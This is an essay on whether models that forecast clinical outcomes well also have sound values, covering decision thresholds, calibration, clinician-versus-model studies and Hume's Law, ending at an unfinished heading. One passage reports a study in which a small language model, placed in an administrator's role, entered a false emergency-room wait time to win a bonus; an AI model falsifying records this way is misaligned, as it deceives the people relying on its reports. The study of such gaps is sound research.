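# Machine competence in welfare judgements, and whether competence implies appropriate values

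## Estimates and values in a life-affecting decision

A welfare judgement is a judgement about how well or badly people will fare under each available option, used to choose between those options. Doctors make such judgements when they offer or withhold treatment, health services when they fund one drug and refuse another, and relatives when they decide for a patient who can no longer speak. Computer models now supply some of the forecasts behind these choices, and people disagree about how much of the choosing the models should also do.

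Suppose a 58-year-old woman calls an out-of-hours medical line. She has felt short of breath since the afternoon, but she has no chest pain and can still speak in full sentences. She may have a chest infection that can wait until morning, or a blood clot in the lung, which needs urgent treatment. The nurse cannot examine her and must either send her to emergency care now or tell her to see her doctor tomorrow.

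Triage often misjudges the urgency of calls like this. In *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024) checked the eventual diagnoses of 1,833 adults who phoned two Dutch out-of-hours centres with shortness of breath in 2020 and 2021. Of these callers, 16.6% had a life-threatening event such as heart failure, a clot in the lung or severe pneumonia. The pandemic raised this figure, with severe COVID-19 accounting for 6.0%. The nurses used a decision tool that proposes an urgency level after about five questions, and they could overrule it. The tool assigned high urgency to 56% of the callers who had a life-threatening event. After nurses and supervising doctors made corrections, the share was 54%. Of the callers whose final urgency rating was low, 12% had a life-threatening event.

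If the risk for the woman on the phone is 12%, whether that is high enough to send her in depends on two things the estimate doesn't include: how bad it would be to send her in unnecessarily, and how bad it would be not to send her in when she needed to go.

### From a probability to an action

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to combine the two. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability if A is done:

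EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Under expected utility theory, the best choice is the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If carrying it were instead worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry with free hands 8, leaving it at home would have an expected utility of 4.4, and the walker should leave it, even though the outcomes are still ranked in the same order. Similarly, everyone on a triage line can agree that a missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip to hospital, but they also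 need to know how much worse it is to decide what to do.

Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what the utility number measures. Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to be the strength of a person's preferences, while the philosopher John Broome takes it to be how good the outcome objectively is. The formula works equally well with any of these definitions. But if utility is strength of preference, there is no obvious way to compare one person's utilities with another's, which is a problem when sending an ambulance to one caller makes another wait.

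For a choice between two actions the formula reduces to a single cut-off. The nurse can make two mistakes. She can refer a caller who did not need it (a false positive), at a cost C_FP. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage*, the plan of a Dutch study of chest-pain calls, mentions unnecessary ambulances, admissions and tests. Or she can keep at home a caller who did need emergency care (a false negative), at a cost C_FN. Let p be the probability that the caller needs emergency care, and count each cost as the loss compared with the right decision for that same caller. Then:

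Expected cost of referring = (1 − p) × C_FP

Expected cost of not referring = p × C_FN

Referring is better when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN. Collecting the terms in p gives the decision threshold:

Refer when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. If that ratio is r, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the threshold from four utilities, one for each combination of ill or well and treated or untreated. The benefit B is what treatment gains for someone who is ill, and the harm H is what it loses for someone who is not. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + B/H), which is the same formula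 with r = B/H. Both errors are measured as differences, so C_FN covers only the harm that delay adds, and the calculation doesn't assume that a promptly treated clot is as good as no clot.

| Missed emergency : needless referral | Decision threshold | Caller with a 12% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1/2 (50%) | stays at home |
| 5:1 | 1/6 (about 17%) | stays at home |
| 10:1 | 1/11 (about 9%) | goes to hospital |
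| 100:1 | 1/101 (about 1%) | goes to hospital |

So two nurses can agree that the risk is 12% and rightly act differently. Of 1,000 callers like this one, 120 have an emergency and 880 do not. If one needless referral counts as one unit of harm, referring everyone does 880 units of harm. Referring no one does 600 units if a missed emergency is five times as bad as a needless referral, as one nurse believes, and 1,200 if it is ten times as bad, as the other believes. Referring everyone does less harm than referring no one only if a missed emergency is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a needless referral. A more exact count of emergencies among such callers would not establish how much worse either nurse should consider a missed emergency.

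Some ratios are still hard to defend. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) discuss men who may need a prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. A father of school-age children may want a lower threshold, and an older man who dreads invasive procedures a higher one. But Vickers and his colleagues think it unreasonable for anyone to require a risk above 20% before having this biopsy, which rules out ratios below 4:1.

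Committees also choose thresholds. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England and Wales, now uses a 3% risk threshold for most urgent referrals for suspected cancer. Few of its earlier recommendations went below 5%. Its guideline group weighed better diagnosis against the financial cost and clinical harm of more referrals. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% raises the implied ratio of the harm of a missed cancer to the harm of an unnecessary referral from 19:1 to about 32:1. For children and young people, the group chose a threshold below 3% but did not specify it.

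The formula separates facts from values less cleanly than it appears to, because the harms it includes depend partly on forecasts of what a treatment will do. Vickers and his co-authors imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of those who take it an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking if a patient's risk is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would drop to 5% even though nobody's values had changed. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a multiplier for how much the patient minds the side effect relative to the disease. Someone who minds it twice as much would take the weaker drug only above a risk of 20%. Two people who disagree about a threshold may therefore disagree about the drug's effects, about how bad the side effect is, or about both, and may not notice which.

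Expected utility theory also has critics. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four problems for it: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. In triage, the everyday problem is imprecise probabilities. A nurse who can say only that the risk is between 5% and 15% gets no clear answer from a threshold of 9%.

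### Ranking patients and stating their risks

The threshold requires calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies. For example, of the people to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. The most common measure of a model's skill, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), does not measure calibration. It measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks people by risk. The AUROC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen caller who had an emergency than to a randomly chosen caller who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

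Consider 300 callers in three groups, and two models that sort them identically.

| Group | Callers | Emergencies | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 100 | 12 | 12% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 40% | 4% |

Model B's figures are model A's divided by ten, a method borrowed from Vickers and colleagues. Both models rank the callers in the same order, so both have an AUROC of about 0.79. At the 9% threshold that goes with a 10:1 ratio, a nurse using model A refers the moderate and severe groups, makes 148 needless referrals and misses 2 emergencies, for a total of 168 units. Using model B, she refers nobody and misses all 54 emergencies, for a total of 540. Referring every caller without consulting a model would have totalled 246, so model B does more harm than having no model, despite its respectable discrimination. Calibration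 alone is not enough either. A third model that assigned 18% to everyone would be right on average, since 54 of the 300 callers have emergencies, but it would be useless for telling one caller from another.

Models in real use have this problem. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Language models can have the same fault. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that models which ranked emergency cases very well mostly stated poorly calibrated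 probabilities.

A model's calibration often fails when the model is used in a new place. A model built in a university hospital, where serious disease is common, tends to overestimate risk in a district where it is rarer. Calibration can also worsen over time as referral habits and treatments change. A model fitted too closely to a small set of records will overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones. Researchers can often correct these errors by re-estimating the model on local outcomes, but someone must first check for them. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, studies of machine learning in medicine omit calibration more often than any other measure.

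Models with similar scores can disagree about an individual. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models for deep vein thrombosis with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. Two were clearly miscalibrated, one overestimating and one underestimating risk over parts of the range, and the five gave the same individuals different risks. If one model puts a caller's risk at 7% and another at 14%, the decision of a nurse with a 9% threshold will depend on which model her employer bought.

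### Three things called competence

Predictive competence is skill at estimating what will happen, measured against recorded outcomes, and it consists mostly of discrimination and calibration. A nurse could forecast perfectly and still hold an indefensible cost ratio, or hold a sound one and ignore it because her manager tracks how many ambulances she sends. People use the word "competent" for forecasting well, for knowing what is right and for being moved to do it, and they easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

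Knowledge of what is right is harder to test than forecasting, because no later event settles whether 5:1 or 10:1 was the proper ratio. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that testing whether a model agrees with people's moral verdicts does not measure this knowledge. A model can agree by predicting what people will call right, which is another forecast. Delphi, a system that models common ethical intuitions, can match popular answers without being able to reason about ethics. The same paper cites work by Albrecht and colleagues in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but made moral errors that people rarely make, and reversed their verdicts when a question was reworded without changing its moral content. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities make a related case in *Nature*. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) reports that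 their paper explains why current tests fall short of proving moral competence, and that they want such proof before anyone relies on a model to allocate organ transplants.

A person can also hold a belief without being moved to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes an antibiotic will cure an infection but is not inclined to take it; she must also want to be cured, or think that she ought to be. Moral judgements seem different, because people who judge an act right usually feel some motivation to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether that motivation is part of the judgement or comes from a separate desire. They test their views against the case of the amoralist, an apparently rational person who seems to make moral judgements but is indifferent to them.

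Some language models show a similar gap between what they judge right and what they choose. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave models short dilemmas both as an onlooker asked which option is right and as the person who must choose. In one, Dana, a hospital administrator, has to record the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A bonus for waits below 30 would pay for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently favoured the honest figure as an onlooker, but in Dana's place it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it chose the option it had judged wrong in about one run in five, more often than in matched versions without the pressure.

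The comparison is imperfect because the models could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, and letting them reason before acting narrowed the gap. The matched versions had the same restriction, however, so it cannot explain the extra effect of pressure. Training also mattered. Of two models built on the same underlying Llama-3.1 weights, Meta's version showed a gap, while the study detected none in the other. Because this single-author study tested small models choosing from fixed menus, the one-in-five rate should not be generalised to larger systems. The study does establish that a model's choice can differ from its stated verdict.

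### Five positions

The positions in the debate differ over which of these competences a machine can have, and which ones a welfare judgement needs.

- Models should make welfare judgements wherever they predict outcomes better than people do, because better predictions mean fewer deaths and less suffering.
- Predictive skill leaves values open, since the same accurate forecasts can serve good priorities or terrible ones.
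- High intelligence brings moral insight, so a system that understood the world well enough would also come to understand what matters and would act accordingly.
- The values that ought to govern a patient's care are the patient's own, and a model can predict them when the patient cannot express them.
- Models should estimate the probabilities, and people should set the priorities that turn those estimates into decisions.

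## The view that models should judge because they predict better

Some people would hand a life-affecting decision to whichever forecaster predicts better, human or machine. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Whether to treat, refer or admit someone depends on a forecast of what will happen to them under each option.
2. People make these forecasts badly and inconsistently, and models often make them better.
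3. Almost everyone involved already agrees that avoidable death and suffering are bad.
4. So the model should decide, or at least people should start from its forecast and need a good reason to depart from it.

On this view, a hospital that keeps a person in charge when a model predicts better accepts extra deaths for the sake of having a person decide. Disagreements about how to weigh one kind of error against another seem minor by comparison. Two nurses may disagree about whether a missed emergency is five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, but both would like to miss fewer emergencies.

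The view has supporters in medicine. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the chief executive of a medical AI start-up thinks it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to ask the most capable models for second opinions. In Utah, according to Fortune (2026), an AI system already prescribes medicine without a physician's involvement, although physicians have warned that this could put patients at risk. Evidence that supports asking for second opinions may fall well short of supporting Utah's practice, because a second opinion leaves the doctor in charge.

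### Clinicians against formulas

The argument goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts with simple formulas. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks the information over informally, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure turns the information into a prediction. Meehl was asking who should combine the evidence, not who should collect it, so both methods can use the same information, including human impressions such as an interviewer's ratings.

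Meehl had about 20 comparisons in 1954, and they favoured the formulas. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later review of his work, he also had to persuade psychologists that the question was real. By 1996 there were 136 studies, covering many kinds of prediction, and Grove and Meehl reported that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the clinical one. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinicians. In about half of the studies or more, then, neither method had a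 substantial advantage. A separate meta-analysis of 67 mental health studies, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

The average difference in accuracy is modest, but it nearly always favours the formula. Even a tie supports using the formula, because it costs very little to run and, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same facts. Researchers have found that even an equation fitted to an expert's own past judgements often predicts outcomes better than the expert does, because it applies the expert's usual weighting of the evidence consistently from case to case.

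Most of these formulas were far simpler than current models, so the old studies don't establish how well a neural network will forecast. But the studies do give experts reason to doubt that they weigh evidence better than a formula.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data behind it, yet this fact outweighs everything the equation includes.

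The same thing can happen on a triage line. If the breathless woman mentions that she stopped taking her blood thinners last week, and the decision tool has no question about them, the nurse has a good reason to send her in, regardless of what the tool recommends.

Many facts can feel like broken legs, but for a yes-or-no forecast there is an exact test of whether they are. Overruling the formula reverses its answer, so overruling improves accuracy only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. If a formula is right 85% of the time, a clinician can improve on it only by picking out cases in which it is wrong more than three times as often as its usual 15%. A real broken leg easily passes this test, but a feeling that the patient sounds well may not. In the Dutch triage study, the staff's corrections did not raise the share of life-threatening cases rated as urgent.

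The person's confidence may matter a good deal. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which triage nurses predicted admissions less accurately than a scoring tool overall, but more accurately when they were highly confident. The earlier researchers suggested using the tool by default and letting nurses overrule it when they feel certain, which is close to the exception Meehl had in mind.

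### Forecasting death

Forecasts of death are easy to check because public records show who died and when. *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' forecasts with a model's for patients aged 65 and over in one academic emergency department. The physicians answered the "surprise question": would you be surprised if this patient died in the next six months? The model, GEST (the Geriatric End-of-Life Screening Tool), used laboratory results, vital signs, demographic details and medical history to calculate each patient's risk. Physicians answered for 3,479 of the 9,256 eligible patients, and 13.3% of those 3,479 died within six months.

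The physicians' answers flagged 83.8% of the patients who died (sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 50.8% of those who survived (specificity). GEST's specificity was 61.5% when the researchers set its threshold to match the physicians' sensitivity, and its sensitivity was 90.0% when they matched the physicians' specificity instead. Out of 1,000 such patients, 133 would die. At equal sensitivity, the physicians and GEST would each flag about 111 of them, but the physicians would also flag about 427 survivors, compared with about 334 for GEST.

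Haimovich and his colleagues call this advantage modest, and the low response rate casts some doubt on its size. If physicians tended to skip patients they found hard to judge, or those who seemed obviously fine, the gap might have been different with a full set of answers.

They then combined the two forecasts in a new equation. This raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.79 for GEST alone to 0.80. Calibration improved more, with the average gap between predicted and observed risk falling from about 4 percentage points to about 1. Some of that improvement may have come from fitting a new equation to this hospital's patients, which could have corrected GEST's probabilities even without the physicians' forecasts. The researchers also modelled asking physicians only when GEST gives an intermediate risk, which would require a physician's answer for as few as 5% of patients.

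Human judgement might still help after a model has issued an alert, when a doctor can look closely at one patient. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a preprint still under peer review, studied a health system where a model alerts hospital doctors to inpatients at high risk of dying, so that they can discuss the goals of care. Between December 2020 and December 2024, doctors responded to 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them. The researchers tried narrowing the list of high-risk patients either by keeping only those whose doctors agreed with the alert, or by ignoring the doctors' responses and raising the model's cut-off from 25% to 50%.

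Neither was much better than chance at distinguishing patients who died within 30 days from those who did not, with AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.57. Relying on the doctors' agreement retained more of the patients who later died, but it also retained more who survived and was less accurate overall. The AUROCs were low partly because every patient on the list had already scored as high-risk, and it is harder to rank patients within such a group than across a whole ward.

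Doctors disagreed with the model more often about younger patients and those who were less severely ill. A mortality model would normally already account for age and severity, so many of these disagreements probably came from weighing known facts differently rather than from facts the model lacked. Doctors also disagreed more about certain diagnoses, including COVID-19, where they might have had an advantage because the disease was new and the model had learned from older records. Any such advantage was too small to improve the forecasts as a whole.

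### Language models as risk estimators

GEST is a risk model built to predict one outcome. A general-purpose language model can also give a probability of death, but it draws on general medical knowledge, and nobody has fitted its answers to actual patient outcomes. Such models have done less well in tests.

*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit*, a 2025 preprint, compared four large language models with APACHE II, an established score that hospitals calculate from a fixed set of measurements. The researchers gave the models records from 70 critically ill patients and asked them to sort the patients into high, intermediate and low risk of dying in hospital. The models tended to overestimate risk and put more patients in the high-risk group than APACHE II did. Only Google's Gemini identified a low-risk group, and only when given summaries of earlier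 hospital stays. The sample was small and came from one hospital, and some of the models were already old.

A larger test in 2026 compared a more recent language model with a stronger competing method. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model, 18 clinical measurements for each of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. They gave the same measurements to XGBoost, a standard machine learning method, which they had trained on recorded deaths among 1,016 other patients from the same three hospitals. XGBoost predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.913, while the language model scored between 0.861 and 0.874, depending on how the researchers worded the request.

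Those scores are respectable, but the probabilities behind them are misleading if taken literally. Of the 435 patients, 86 died in hospital. The table shows roughly what happens if a doctor treats any probability of 50% or more as a prediction of death.

| Forecaster | Deaths missed (of 86) | Survivors flagged (of 349) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 36 | 17 |
| Language model, plain request | 3 | 154 |
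| Language model, shown examples | 1 | 216 |
| Language model, asked to reason in steps | 9 | 122 |

All the examples in the third row were patients who had died, which may be why the language model then flagged so many survivors. The cut-off that best balances the two kinds of error is about 16% for XGBoost and between 74% and 88% for the language model. At those cut-offs, XGBoost made fewer errors of both kinds. A doctor who applied a 9% cut-off to the language model's figures would flag most of the patients in the unit.

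XGBoost had the advantage of training on data from the same hospitals, and Kuo and her colleagues didn't formally test calibration. Still, their results fit what Yamin and colleagues found with emergency cases. Anyone who argues from better prediction therefore has to specify which model they mean. The best evidence on predicting mortality favours purpose-built models that have been tested against actual deaths, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot that states its estimates just as confidently.

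### Long-run disease risk and new hospitals

Models can also make predictions about a far wider range of diseases than any doctor can. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) describes Delphi-2M, which is unrelated to the ethics system called Delphi. It adapts the design behind GPT language models to medical histories, and predicts a person's rates of more than 1,000 diseases from their past illnesses. The researchers trained it on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It was about as accurate as existing models built for single diseases, and it can simulate a person's possible future health for up to 20 years. The researchers also found that it had learned biases from its training data. They did not compare it with doctors, so the study is evidence of the model's breadth but not of how much better than a doctor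 it predicts.

The researchers then tested Delphi-2M on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing any of its parameters. Few of the comparisons with clinicians include a test on a new population. GEST was compared with the physicians of one emergency department, and XGBoost was compared with the language model on patients from the hospitals where XGBoost was trained. Models are often poorly calibrated in a new place, while the doctors there have had years to get used to their patients. A hospital that buys a model because it did well elsewhere can't assume that it will beat the local staff, and would need to run the comparison again.

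### Forecasting admission

The largest recent comparison of human and model predictions was about hospital admission. At six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, 574 triage nurses recorded a yes-or-no prediction of whether each patient would be admitted. Nover and colleagues compared the nurses' predictions for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024 with those of a model trained on earlier visits.

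The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted in 81.6% of cases, and the model, at a threshold of 30%, did so in 85.4%. But the hospitals admitted only about one in five of these patients, so predicting no admission every time would have been right about 80% of the time. Correctly predicted admissions and false alarms are therefore more useful to compare than overall accuracy. For every 1,000 visits, the nurses correctly predicted about 126 admissions and raised about 115 false alarms, while the model correctly predicted about 138 and raised about 90.

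Adding the nurses' answers to the model's did not improve accuracy. At a threshold of 50%, the model alone was right 86.7% of the time, and the combination was right 86.2% of the time. But the study counted each nurse's answer as a vote regardless of the nurse's confidence, so it could not test whether confident nurses should overrule the model.

The model also relied on the nurses' work. Its inputs included their triage notes and the triage urgency score, which was one of its three strongest single predictors. It did better than the nurses partly by combining their observations more consistently than they did, as Meehl's result would suggest. This is a poor argument for doing without nurses, because the model would lose some of its best information if they left.

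Admission also differs from death as an outcome because staff decide it. A model that predicts admission well has learned what these hospitals usually do, including any mistakes they usually make. That suits Nover and colleagues' purpose of reserving beds earlier, but it would be much less suitable for deciding who needs a bed. The scores also depend on how admission is defined. Nover and colleagues cite a review in which counting short observation stays as admissions raised a model's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.93. DHInsights' *AI outperforms nurses at predicting ER admissions in Mount Sinai study* (2025) notes that the Mount Sinai researchers ran the predictions offline, so they had no effect on anyone's care.

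### Naming the disease

The results that drew the most attention in 2026 concerned diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points: when the patient arrived, after a doctor's first assessment, and on admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, they mostly said they couldn't tell.

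The journal *Science* published the study in April 2026. In that version, according to the medical reference service epocrates, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 of 76 patients on arrival (67.1%), while the two physicians did so for 38 (50.0%) and 42 (55.3%). The gap narrowed as more information came in. At admission, in the preprint's set of 79 cases, the model reached 79.7% and the better physician 75.9%, a difference of three patients.

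The study's less quoted results matter more here. The researchers compared disease probabilities estimated by an earlier version, o1-preview, with the estimates of 553 practitioners on five primary care cases. The model did about as well as the older GPT-4, and was clearly better on only one case. On another set of cases, it typically listed 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than physicians did. Its clearest advantage was in naming diseases, but applying a decision threshold requires probabilities.

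Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a related complaint in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He said the press release referred to emergency room decisions, but the model had given second opinions on diagnosis and had managed no patients. Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this. They call the emergency test a proof of concept and note that emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The model also worked from text alone. Arjun Manrai, one of the senior researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that the findings don't support replacing doctors, whatever companies may claim.

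Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports Microsoft's claim that its new tool is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The tool simulates a panel of experts working through a case step by step. A generalist would normally call in a specialist for complex cases, so this does not show that the tool would do better across an ordinary day's patients.

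Skill at diagnosis may not bring skill at judging urgency either. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* describes an earlier comparison on 500 patients, with emergency doctors' ratings as the standard. Triage nurses underrated the urgency of 3.4% of the patients in the most urgent category, while the most accurate AI model underrated 42.6%. Newer models may do much better, but showing this would require testing them on urgency as well as diagnosis.

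### Relying on a model that nobody can explain

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two views of whether a doctor may rely on a model that has passed every test of accuracy but is too complex for anyone to follow why it gave a particular answer. On the Validation View, the doctor may rely on the model if it has passed the kind of testing that medicine requires of drugs and devices. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism remains unknown after decades of research, because trials have shown they work. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs to understand why the model gave this answer for this patient.

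Supporters of validation doubt that current explanations of AI models are very useful. A heat map can mark the part of a lung scan that most influenced the model without showing why that part mattered. The doctor is then likely to assume that the model responded to whatever she would have looked for herself. When a second program produces explanations afterwards, they may also be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Holm replies that a simplified account can still be a real explanation. The ideal gas law helps people understand gases even though it leaves out a lot about how actual gases behave. He accepts that explanations of AI models still have to meet that standard.

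Holm favours explanation where doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the side effects. She will want to know why this is likely to work better than the alternatives, which the system's high accuracy doesn't explain. Holm allows that accuracy alone may sometimes be enough for other decisions.

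His argument seems right for the breast cancer patient, but weaker for most of the forecasts compared above. A physician who answers the surprise question gives no reasons either, and a manager reserving beds mainly needs accurate numbers. The broken leg example gives a more general reason to want some insight into a model. A nurse who learns an important fact has to know whether the model has already taken it into account. Otherwise, the nurse might count the fact twice by adjusting the forecast, or ignore it by leaving the forecast alone. A list of inputs is mostly enough to tell for a model like GEST, but it is much harder to tell which facts affected the answer of a language model that has read the patient's whole record.

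### How much agreement the argument needs

The third premise, that nearly everyone agrees avoidable death and suffering are bad, supports some conclusions better than others. It is enough for choosing between two forecasters when one makes fewer errors of both kinds. The Mount Sinai model missed fewer admissions than the nurses and raised fewer false alarms, so people should prefer its forecasts whether they think a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm or fifty times as bad. The same holds for GEST and the surprise question, since GEST can match the physicians on one kind of error and make fewer of the other.

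The agreement ends when somebody has to set the threshold. In the study by Haimovich and colleagues, the more sensitive of GEST's two settings finds about 8 more of the patients who will die for every 1,000 patients, and flags about 93 more who will survive. That is between 11 and 12 extra survivors flagged for each extra death predicted. Whether the more sensitive setting is better depends on how bad it is to miss a dying patient compared with needlessly raising the subject of death with someone who will live.

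A supporter of the argument can answer that a committee could set the ratio once, as NICE did with its 3% threshold for suspected cancer, and leave the model to apply it to each patient. This would work in many cases, but the committee would then be making a judgement that the model's accuracy did not provide, and the model would only be applying it.

Error totals also don't show who bears the errors. A model could miss fewer emergencies overall than nurses do but miss more among people with sparse medical records, such as recent immigrants. Choosing the model for its lower total means accepting that a gain for some patients makes up for a loss to others. People who agree that every death from a missed emergency is bad may still reject that trade-off.

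In end-of-life screening, often nobody expects to prevent the death that the model predicts. The prediction is useful because it prompts a doctor to ask what the patient wants from the time left. One patient may want every treatment that could add a month, and another may want to go home. Neither death records nor a more accurate estimate of when they will die can show which of them is right.

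## The view that predictive skill leaves values open

A patient who wants to live as long as possible, a patient who wants to go home, and an insurer deciding whom to drop can all use the same survival forecast. Critics of handing decisions to the best forecaster start from this fact. An accurate forecast helps its users pursue the aims they already have, so skill at forecasting does not ensure that those aims are good.

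At least five separate arguments support this objection. People often treat them as one, but they prove different things, and some have little force against someone who already agrees that avoidable deaths are bad.

### From "is" to "ought"

The oldest argument comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. An "ought", he wrote, expresses a new relation, and it seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that it could be deduced from others entirely different from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no evaluative conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare and other philosophers who accept this claim call it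 Hume's Law.

Here is how it applies to the breathless woman on the phone:

1. She has a 12% chance of a life-threatening event.
2. People who have such an event do much better if they reach hospital early.
3. So the nurse ought to send her in.

Someone could accept the first two statements and reject the third without contradiction, for instance because they think a needless referral is as bad as a missed emergency. The third statement follows only with a further premise, such as that the nurse ought to refer anyone whose risk is above 9%. A more accurate forecast would not supply that premise.

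Logicians have found odd exceptions to Hume's Law. From "she is 58" it follows that either she is 58 or the nurse ought to send her in, because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. Arthur Prior published a similar example in 1960. If the "either–or" statement counts as evaluative, an evaluative conclusion has followed from a fact. If it counts as factual, combining it with the factual statement "she is not 58" yields the conclusion that the nurse ought to send her in, so an "ought" again follows from factual statements alone. These exceptions matter for stating Hume's Law exactly, but they don't help the nurse, who can't learn what to do from a statement that is true merely because of the caller's age.

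Scholars also disagree about whether Hume meant anything so sweeping. On another reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, he meant that people could not have discovered right and wrong by reasoning alone, because they first had to respond to the facts with approval or disapproval. Someone who already has moral concepts from such responses could infer particular moral conclusions from facts about what observers approve of. This reading leaves more room for machines to reach moral conclusions, since a model can learn facts about approval from data, but the values would still have come from people's responses.

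Under Hume's Law, factual premises alone can't establish what ought to be done. The argument for letting the better forecaster decide doesn't break this rule, because it also assumes that avoidable death and suffering are bad. The law shows only that the argument depends on this assumption, which is too vague to set a threshold.

### How much evidence is enough

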